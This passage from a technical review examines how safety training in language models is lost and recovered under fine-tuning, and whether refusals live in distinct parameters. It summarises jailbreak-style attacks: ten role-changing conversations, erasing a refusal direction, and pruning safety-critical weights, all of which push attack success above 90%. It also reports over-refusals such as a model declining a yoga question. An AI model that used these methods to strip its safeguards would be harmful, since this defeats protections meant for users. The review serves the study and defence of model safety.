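The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but nearly all the stretching happens in the weak one.

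The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets at once. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the current examples, so the pretraining text can affect it only through the weights it has already shaped. Those weights might still favour the old behaviour, but the theorem does not establish this. In the theorem, the model's fit to the pretraining data also gets worse, but more slowly than its fit to the safety data. This difference would explain why alignment is fragile, but the model is moving away from both datasets rather than returning to either.

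### Evidence from fine-tuning experiments

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models in three steps and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones. Imitating earlier checkpoints gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. However, some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may just have been easier to predict.

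In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues measured how fast safety disappeared. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret the initial fall as a return to the pretrained state and the levelling off as resistance to leaving it.

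But the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and its unsafe answers taught the model the behaviour that appeared. Such training would make a model less safe even if it had no tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour. To isolate reversion, the later data should be neutral, so that any drift toward the pretrained behaviour cannot come from what that data teaches.

Later training can also reverse misaligned behaviour quickly. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained base models to give misaligned answers, then trained them on benign ones. Misbehaviour fell sharply within a few training steps, much as safe behaviour had when they trained safe models on unsafe data. Huang and colleagues derive both results from the model's current behaviour, though a pull toward pretraining could also explain them.

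Their derivation splits the gradient, prediction minus target, into its two parts. The target part pushes the model toward the new data, and the prediction part pushes it away from what it would have written. Huang and colleagues call the second effect the rebound force. In their simplest case it is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^{+}\sum_i (q_i^{+})^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i (q_i^{-})^2,$$

where $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer, and $q_i^{+}$ and $q_i^{-}$ are the probabilities of the next token $i$ within each kind. The sums are large when answers of that kind nearly always continue in the same way. Suppose both sums are 0.5. A model that is aligned 95% of the time feels a force of −0.45, and one that is misaligned 95% of the time feels +0.45. Each moves toward the middle, and the size of the pretraining set appears nowhere in the formula.

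The formula also predicts that narrow safety training wears off faster. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Among models that started out equally safe, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster. This happened even when the later training used Alpaca's everyday instructions, which is consistent with models reverting without being trained on harmful data. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not measure the forces themselves in models of this size.

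Bach and colleagues come closer to measuring which way a model moves under benign fine-tuning. They compared each fine-tuned model's output probabilities with those of its pretrained and aligned versions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. These are the results after training on different selections from the Dolly dataset.

| Examples used | Llama: distance to pretrained | Llama: distance to aligned | Qwen: distance to pretrained | Qwen: distance to aligned |
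|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Gradients near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The data selections that damaged safety most also left the models closest to their pretrained versions. This is the best evidence here for reversion under harmless data, but it does not show what causes it. The large-gradient group contains short answers, and a chat model that learns to write tersely from them could produce output closer to the base model's even if its weights hold no tendency to return to their pretrained state. Bach and colleagues looked for such a tendency in the weights and found a weak relation in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

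### Alignment set in pretraining

If models do revert to pretraining, developers could try to make the pretrained behaviour safer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary text. Two others also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The fourth used text with most discussion of AI filtered out.

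The test gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or the AI's own. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 45% of the scenarios that had matching documents, and the model trained on good examples did so in 9%. On scenarios without matching documents, the figures were 40% and 6%, so the effect extended to cases the training text didn't cover.

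All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model's rate was 34% and the better model's was still 9%. Plaut's formula would put the persistence share at 100%, because the better model lost nothing. But the gap between the two narrowed from 36 to 25 points, because post-training improved the ordinary model.

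Tice and colleagues then tested elasticity directly by training the models further on 1.86 million harmless conversations, about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python. If the models had reverted, the ordinary one would have moved back toward 45%. Reversion would have been even clearer in the model pretrained on bad examples, which had started at 51% but misbehaved less often than the ordinary model after post-training. All the models roughly kept the rates they had at the end of post-training.

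| | Ji and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training toward good behaviour | 1,000 to 10,000 fine-tuning examples | Full post-training, preceded in one version by aligned documents in pretraining |
| Later data | 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour | 1.86 million harmless conversations |
| Test | Scores for written answers | Choice between two described actions |
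| Result | A fast fall, then levelling off | Little change |

The most important difference between the two studies is the data used in later training. Ji and colleagues trained their models toward the opposite behaviour, while Tice and colleagues used material unrelated to the test. Both results could therefore be correct, but Tice and colleagues' result counts against the idea that any further training brings back the pretrained behaviour.

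It does not show that refusals would survive the same treatment. The scenarios concern deception and power-seeking rather than harmful requests, and the models did not write their own answers. The models had also seen the multiple-choice questions in mid-training and post-training, so part of the later data was familiar. As in Plaut's study, it would help to check plasticity, in this case by comparing Python scores before and after the later training.

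Good examples in pretraining also did not protect the models from later fine-tuning on harmful data. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about sport. All became broadly misaligned, including the one that had started at 9% misalignment.

### How far the effects of pretraining last

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents, then on maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model given good examples still did best and the one given bad examples worst, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the good and bad examples produced mostly similar scores. The lasting effect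 may therefore have been a tendency to answer one kind of question well.

A lasting effect can also be easy to override. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign ships according to a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the most profitable choice also followed the charter. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

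Although the mid-training documents were much greater in volume, the few conflicting examples had far more influence because they settled a choice that the other 8,028 examples had left open. The reverse experiment, which first taught a model to maximise profit, produced a similar but smaller shift, from 92% to 46%. Other training methods may preserve more of what mid-training teaches. Baines and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as a case in which some effects lasted through reinforcement learning.

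When harmless fine-tuning does bring out harmful answers, those answers need not have appeared in the pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used an invented medical world in which drugs lead to good or bad outcomes, and defined harm as telling someone which drug would cause a given bad outcome. The pretraining text contained no such statements, but it kept statements in the other direction, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". The model had inferred the harmful direction from these statements. It refused direct harmful requests after safety training, but after harmless fine-tuning its attack success rate was 43.2%.

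Removing all mention of bad outcomes brought the attack success rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues got a better result by keeping the statements about side effects and adding short safety judgements throughout the pretraining text and again in safety training. After harmless fine-tuning, that model had an attack success rate of 2.2% and 75.0% accuracy on safe questions. It had learned the same facts about the drugs as the model trained on unfiltered text without the judgements, but it had also been trained to judge safety during pretraining. These were very small models in an artificial world.

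## Lost behaviour and behaviour that can be recovered

Later training can raise a model's attack success rate (ASR) either by erasing whatever produced its refusals or by leaving it in place but unused, much as a person can fail to recall a name but still recognise it on hearing it. The higher ASR does not show which happened. Restoring the refusals should take more training if their source was erased, and a recovery test tries to measure this difference by briefly retraining the model on a few old examples.

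### Relearning as a measure of memory

Psychologists have used relearning to measure memory since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published his experiments with lists of nonsense syllables. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* describes the score he used, called savings. If a list takes $L$ repetitions to learn at first and $L_t$ repetitions to relearn after a time $t$, savings are

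$$Q(t) = \frac{L - L_t}{L}.$$

Savings are 0.5 if relearning takes half as long as the original learning, and zero if it takes just as long. The score can reveal memory that a recall test misses, because someone who cannot recite a single syllable may still relearn the list in fewer repetitions than it first took.

Faster relearning can also come from practice at memorising lists. Suppose a list took 20 repetitions to learn at first and takes 12 now, giving savings of 0.4. If an unfamiliar list of the same difficulty now takes 15, practice accounts for five of the eight saved repetitions, and memory of the original list for only three. A recovery test on a neural network has the same problem. Ebbinghaus also had only one subject, and *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* points out that such a design can't show whether other people forget in the same way.

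### Image classifiers that regain old tasks

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, ran recovery tests on image classifiers. They trained networks on five sequences of tasks, including Split MNIST and a sequence of 20 tasks with five categories of photograph each, and saved a checkpoint after every task. Before testing each checkpoint on each task, including tasks the network had not reached yet, they trained it for ten steps on 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples of that task.

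Without any examples, networks with no protection against forgetting often did little better than guessing on old tasks. After five examples, their accuracy came close to its earlier best and to that of networks that had replayed old examples throughout training. The paper counts examples per task in one place and per class in another, so for a task with ten classes, "five examples" could mean five pictures or fifty.

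Recovery alone does not show that the networks remembered the old tasks, because a network that has learned to sort many kinds of photograph can pick up a new kind from very few examples. Tasks the network has not yet learned serve as the control, since it cannot remember them. Suppose five examples raise accuracy from 20% to 70% on an old task and from 20% to 50% on a new one. Ordinary fast learning then explains 30 of the 50 points gained on the old task, and only the other 20 are evidence of memory. Inamdar and colleagues found that their networks gained significantly more on old tasks than on new ones.

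This comparison is fair only if the old and new tasks are equally hard. Most tasks in a sequence count as new for the early checkpoints and as old for the later ones, so differences in difficulty should largely cancel out. Later checkpoints have also had more training, which could help them learn any task faster, but most networks adapted about as quickly late in a sequence as early in it.

Inamdar and colleagues also measure how early the improvement comes, with a score they call per-shot plasticity. Let $l_k$ be a network's error after $k$ examples, and let $\bar{l}$ be its average error along the curve from zero to $K$ examples. The score rescales this average so that the worst error on the curve counts as 1 and the best as 0:

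$$\text{per-shot plasticity} = \frac{\bar{l} - \min_k l_k}{\max_k l_k - \min_k l_k}.$$

This follows their description in words. The formula as printed subtracts the minimum before it divides by the number of examples, which can give values above 1. Lower is better. In this invented example, two networks start and finish with the same errors:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Per-shot plasticity |
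|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, error | 80% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 30% | 0.11 |
| Network 2, error | 80% | 75% | 70% | 55% | 30% | 0.50 |

The score depends only on the shape of the curve. A network whose error falls from 80% to 78% after one example and then stays there scores 0.05, better than either network in the table, although it has regained almost nothing. Replay methods got poor scores in the experiment despite their high accuracy. A recovery test should therefore report the errors as well as the speed.

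Each adapted network was tested only on the task it had just practised, so the results don't show how the ten steps affected its performance on other tasks. A language model that regains its refusals but can no longer do the customer's task has not recovered in a useful sense.

### Ten examples to remove refusals and ten to restore them

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a much larger recovery in refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in their test set. They trained it for ten passes on the ten conversations that Qi and colleagues had written to give a model a new, obedient role, after which it failed to refuse 99.8% of the test requests. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests from another source, and trained the altered model on these for ten passes. Its failure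 rate on the test set dropped to 0.77%.

Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that ten examples could erase safety training on more than 100,000. They call this kind of loss spurious forgetting, in which performance falls but the underlying knowledge remains. In their account, the model loses "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to the task.

The test requests addressed the model in its new role, while the ten requests used for recovery, as printed, did not, so the refusals carried over to wording that the recovery examples lacked. But the score counts only refusals. In one of the ten examples, the response is a refusal to explain how to evict a tenant legally, as if the question were about illegal eviction. Zheng and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, so some of the recovery may be a general tendency to refuse.

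They also tried to prevent the loss by freezing part of the network during the role-changing training. With the lowest six layers frozen, the model failed to refuse only 1.15% of the requests, compared with 79.6% with three frozen. The sample answers from the six-layer version show no sign of the new role, so freezing may have worked by stopping the model from learning the role.

### Invented biographies as a stricter test

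For a more controlled test, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. They trained a network from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about people in those biographies. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, and was around 20% at the end of training.

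To test recovery, they retrained copies of the network on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and still returned to 96% for the checkpoint from the end of training on the new people.

This test is much stronger because the answers in the experiment are arbitrary. Retraining a network on some people's birthdays can restore its ability to answer such questions, but it provides no information about when anybody else was born. If the network answers correctly about the others, it must have kept those facts. Zheng and colleagues also ran the same retraining on checkpoints from pretraining, because a network that has not yet learned the facts should score close to zero however well it learns the format.

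Their formal definition of spurious forgetting requires this separation. Let $M_A$ be the model after learning task $A$, $M_B$ the same model after further training on task $B$, and $M_{A'}$ the model after a final round on recovery data $A'$, which share no knowledge with $A$ or $B$. If $\ell_A$ is the loss on task $A$, forgetting is spurious when

$$\ell_A(M_B) \gg \ell_A(M_A) \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_A(M_{A'}) = \ell_A(M_A).$$

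The ten refusals do not clearly meet this condition. A refusal of one harmful request is close to a correct answer to all the others, so training a model on ten refusals more or less shows it the answers to the test. Using different requests for training and testing doesn't help much, because the model can pass by learning a single new rule.

### Facts that return without replay

Some lost abilities come back without retraining on old examples. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks of TRACE, it scored 71% on judging the tone of financial statements just after learning that task. Its score fell to zero after a later stage on science questions, then rose to 62% after the next stage, on arithmetic. Arithmetic training doesn't teach a model to judge the tone of financial statements, so the model must have kept much of that ability while scoring zero.

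Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, explain how this can happen with facts. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as city names, into two halves, one for each group. They then trained the network on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

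Recall of A's facts collapsed before the network had learned the new ones. It partly recovered as the network learned the new facts, even though A never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, without this collapse and recovery.

A simplified network shows why. It represents each question by a list of numbers called a key, and all keys have a part in common, as all questions about hometowns do. Let $\alpha$ measure the size of this common part. The network turns the key of an old fact $a$ into a hidden state $h_a$, from which it reads the answer. During training on the new facts, the hidden state changes at a rate of approximately

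$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B,$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts, that is, the average gradient of their loss with respect to their hidden states. In words, the old fact's hidden state moves in whatever direction reduces the average error on the new facts, and moves faster if the questions have more in common. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact $a$ is, so all the old facts shift together. The shift pushes their predictions toward B's half of the answers, but the differences between the old facts survive. If the new answers come from both halves, their errors largely cancel and there is little common shift.

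The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales every hidden state to the same length. Suppose the part that identifies one particular fact has length 1, and the common shift is at right angles to it with length 3. After rescaling to a total length of 1, the identifying part has length 0.32. If the shift shrinks to length 1, the identifying part's rescaled length rises to 0.71. Early in training, shrinking the identifying parts helps because the network's specific predictions about the new people are wrong. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, so further training reduces it, which also makes the old facts readable again.

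The slower damage comes from changes that differ from fact to fact. When a new fact's key resembles an old fact's key, learning the new fact moves the answer for the old one toward the new answer. These changes accumulate, and they remain after the common shift shrinks.

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation in the transformer. For each type of question, they subtracted the part of the change in output scores that was common to all of A's facts. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion.

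They also tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on real facts it knew. When the new facts were arbitrary, assigning random cities and employers to invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall never recovered through training. The type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful. But removing the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Facts can therefore remain in a model even when continued training never restores recall of them.

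These experiments concern facts, and nobody has shown that refusals behave the same way. If they did, everyday instruction data would probably resemble the real products more than the invented people. Training on such data mostly rewards helpful answers, so a shift toward them would stay useful, and further training would not tend to reverse it.

### From restored refusals to intact safety

It is tempting to conclude from Zheng and colleagues' safety experiment that the model never lost its safety training. That conclusion needs four premises.

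1. *The role-changing data had removed the refusals.* The scores establish this for requests that address the model in its new role.
2. *The ten refusals brought back the same behaviour.* The refusal rate returned to almost its old value. Whether the model also answered the same harmless requests as before is unknown.
3. *Ten refusals could not have taught this behaviour to a model that never had it.* Checking this requires a control model without safety training. Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they had no such control.
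4. *A model that still has the means to refuse counts as safe.* This is a choice about what "safety" means, and a poor one for anybody who has to use the model.

The missing control is a serious gap because refusing seems easy to teach. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 harmful examples, then on a single refusal repeated ten times. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at each point.

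| Model | Originally | After harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up safer than they had been originally. Mistral gave 54 harmful answers to 330 requests, compared with 78 originally, which suggests that the refusal taught the model something new as well as restoring old behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay of written refusals had a larger effect of this kind on a Mistral model.

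Zhang and colleagues' results also contain some evidence for recovery. The same refusal brought each of the three models to within about seven points of its own starting level, and the models kept their original order. This would be less likely if they had learned to refuse from scratch, though the models may also differ in how readily they learn to refuse.

Their explanation for the speed fits both accounts. They compared the weight changes that training on one general refusal would make with the average over a set of 256 refusals, and found that the main directions overlapped strongly, with scores of 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. One refusal therefore pushes a model in nearly the same direction as a whole safety dataset. That would make refusals quick to restore, but also quick to teach for the first time. The same uncertainty applies to Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples reverse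 the damage from 100 harmless ones.

A suitable control would be a model with the same pretraining and instruction training but no safety training. It would then be trained on the same role-changing data and the same refusals. If ten refusals are enough to teach any model to refuse, both models will finish near 0%, so the evaluator should test after every few weight updates to see whether one gets there faster. Even this control would have learned something about refusing, because people refuse things in ordinary web text.

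Failing to recover a behaviour would not prove that it had been erased either, because the result can depend on which examples are used. Zhang and colleagues damaged a Llama-2 model until its attack success rate was 95.2%, then tried to recover its safety behaviour with one example refusal at a time. Each of two refusals of general requests brought the rate to zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Someone who had tried only the malware example might have concluded that part of the safety training was gone.

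### What recoverability is worth in practice

A safeguard that can be restored gives no protection until someone restores it. Between the two rounds of training, Zheng and colleagues' model refused almost no harmful requests, and a user would have seen the same behaviour whether the refusals had been erased or were only inaccessible. Evaluators who want to know how safe a model is to use should therefore report the attack success rate measured before any recovery training, because a rate measured afterwards describes a model that has had additional safety training.

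Recoverability affects how much work a repair takes. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute of extra computing time to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) on a fine-tuned Llama-2 model from 15.4% to zero, with almost no loss of performance on the customer's task. A company that hosts fine-tuned models could do this for every customer without knowing whether the repair restored the old refusal behaviour or taught it anew. But the repair helps only if the company controls the final model.

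The argument from quick recovery also applies to unsafe behaviour. If ten refusals show that safety survived the role-changing data, then the ten role-changing conversations show that willingness to help with harmful requests survived the original safety training. The evidence is better that dangerous knowledge survived. The ten conversations contained no harmful content, so the dangerous information in the model's later answers must already have been in the model, as in the biography experiment. But the conversations may have taught the model a new willingness to use that knowledge, just as the ten refusals may have taught it to refuse.

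Guo and colleagues likewise hold that safety training leaves a model's representations of harmful content in place and changes only what the model does with them. Ji and colleagues make a stronger claim, that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. A model can keep the representations without having that tendency.

A developer can test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it by training the model further and seeing whether the ability returns. The recovery data should encourage compliance without containing any of the dangerous information, and the evaluator should check both whether the model answers and whether its answers are correct. The control is a model that never learned the information, like Li and colleagues' small model, whose pretraining text left out all mention of bad outcomes from drugs. If the safety-trained model gives correct harmful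 answers after the recovery training and the control does not, the safety training left the ability in place.

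## Whether safety has parameters of its own

Elastic weight consolidation and A-GEM protect an old task during later training. Both assume that the old task depends on something in the network that the new task doesn't need. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that a growing number of defences for fine-tuned models assume the same about safety. If that assumption is correct, a provider could lock the safety-relevant part of a model and let customers train the rest. But if safety shares its weights with everything else, any such lock also restricts what the customer's model can learn.

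### Directions, subspaces and projections

A training update is a list of changes, one per weight. A direction fixes the proportions among the changes, for example 3 units on the first weight for every 4 on the second. A subspace contains every update formed by combining a given set of directions. Projecting an update onto a subspace keeps the part inside it, and projecting the update away from the subspace keeps the rest.

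Suppose a model has three weights and its refusals depend only on the first two. The update (3, 4, 12) splits into (3, 4, 0), which lies in the safety subspace, and (0, 0, 12), which doesn't. Their squared lengths are 25 and 144, so the subspace contains 25/169, or 15%, of the update's "energy". A defence would discard the first part and apply the second. Real subspaces rarely line up with individual weights, but the calculation is the same. For a single direction $\hat r$ of length 1, projecting it out of a vector $x$ gives

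$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

Researchers also apply this calculation to activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular prompt. Unlike weights, activations change from prompt to prompt, so a direction in the activations is not a set of weights that a provider could freeze.

### The case for localised safety

The best-known evidence comes from activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at each layer and at several positions in the prompt, then kept the direction that worked best on separate prompts. In 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, erasing this direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless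 requests, including one for the benefits of yoga, which a model declined because it said yoga could be dangerous.

Later work found more structure. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, but steering a model along them produced a shared trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

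For weights, the classic study is by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight $w$ in two Llama-2 chat models by

$$I(w) = \left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss on a set of examples would change if the weight were zero. They listed the weights that scored highest on refusals and struck out those that also scored high on ordinary instructions. Deleting the remaining weights, about 3% of the model, raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score about 37% on these tasks, so even that loss may not be small.

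Without the striking out, however, deleting the weights with the highest safety scores also cut general accuracy to about 35%, roughly the level of guessing. The weights that mattered most for refusals were also among the most important for other tasks.

Some researchers still design methods around the idea that safety is localised in particular parameters. *NeST* (2026) trains only a small set of safety-relevant neurons and freezes the rest of the model. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that protecting safety-critical weights kept the loss of safety within 1% over 1,000 steps of instruction fine-tuning. Many of these weights were in the middle layers of ordinary models but in the late layers of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

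A safety region should not depend much on which harmful requests the researchers used to find it. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran existing methods for finding such regions, each on ten datasets. They measured overlap as the number of components found every time divided by the number found at least once. For most settings it was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell sharply when they removed components that also served ordinary requests, in one case from 0.62 to 0.16. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable region.

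The overlap is still far above chance. One method reached 0.29 when selecting 1% of the weights, whereas ten random selections of that size would have practically nothing in common. But that method uses the score above, which multiplies by the weight itself, so large weights tend to rank high whatever the data, and this may explain part of the overlap.

### Projecting updates onto a supposed safety subspace

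Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a safety subspace could be used to lock in safety training. They used base and aligned versions of five models, three from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from the Llama family, each with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted the base weights from the aligned ones to get everything that post-training changed. Singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in each weight matrix by how much of that change they account for, and the top directions form the candidate safety subspace. For a second candidate, they trained base models on safe answers only and decomposed the resulting change in weights.

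They next fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and projected each update onto the candidate subspace. A subspace specific to safety should contain much of the harmful update and little of the maths update. The candidate subspace contained about the same share of each update, and no more than random subspaces of the same size did.

However, equal shares had different effects. The table shows the results of applying only the part of an update that lies in a quarter of the directions, either the top quarter from the alignment change or a random quarter from the same decomposition. Harm is a judge's average score from 1 to 5.

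| Model | Maths: before | Random quarter | Top quarter | Full update | Harm: before | Random quarter | Top quarter | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% | 50% | 53% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% | 63% | 64% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 75% | 74% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 16% | 21% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
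| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 23% | 24% | 30% | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

The top directions made harmful training more effective in all five models and maths training more effective in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions help with learning of any kind and have no special connection with safety. They slightly overstate the result by describing the two effects as equal. On Llama 2 7B, the top quarter of directions produced 36% of the full rise in harm, compared with 10% for a random quarter, while the figures for maths were 40% and 30%. On Llama 3.2 1B, the top directions helped maths training more than harmful training. The tables give no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise.

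The reverse experiment is closer to what a defence would do. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then projected the update away from the candidate subspace. If the subspace held the harm, this should have made the models safer while leaving their maths alone. Instead both fell together. Training on the mixture had raised Llama 2 7B from 20% to 30% in maths and from 1.74 to 3.08 in harm. With half of the directions gone, it scored 25% and 2.15. Random halves gave 25 to 26% and 2.09 to 2.15, so targeting the alignment directions brought no advantage. (The caption of this table describes projection onto the subspace and the text describes projection away from it, but on this model it makes almost no difference which half remains.)

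To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, they compared pairs of updates. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are perpendicular unit directions that span the main parts of two updates, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top} Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. The overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the largest in any layer of any model, although one might expect them to use the same subspace because they change safety in opposite directions. In the main comparison, the largest overlap was between maths and harmful training.

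The activation results were similar. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts. The weight results also held for a model safety-trained with direct preference optimisation, and when projection was applied to single layers. In the two models checked, projection didn't noticeably reduce general knowledge or increase refusals of harmless prompts, so neither explains the harm scores.

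Neither candidate subspace isolates safety well. The first comes from the alignment change, which includes everything else that post-training taught. The smallest Qwen model's maths score rose from 21% in its base version to 47% in its aligned version, so the top directions are unlikely to serve safety alone. The second comes from safety training only, but that training had little effect. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own aligned version scored 1.74. The experiments therefore give good evidence against two common ways of finding a safety subspace, but weaker evidence that none exists.

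### A concentrated and fragile behaviour

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues argue that refusals depend on very few directions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples, which brought the ASR to 0%. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 everyday Alpaca instructions, only 25 weight updates at their settings. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, before and after full fine-tuning.

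| Model | Extra safety examples | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA | Exam questions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 256 | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen | 256 | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

Guo and colleagues stress that safety collapsed while other abilities suffered much less. The Qwen results support this well, but Llama lost 14 to 16 points on the exam questions, so the training damaged that model more broadly. LoRA protected safety strongly at this scale, but after 5,000 examples the attack success rate with LoRA was between 17% and 59%.

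Their explanation starts from Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's outputs react to small weight changes. For $N$ examples, with $g_i$ the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer to example $i$, they estimate it as

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how sensitive the answers are along different directions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. Extra safety training made the refusals about a hundred times less sensitive in most layers. After the 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers.

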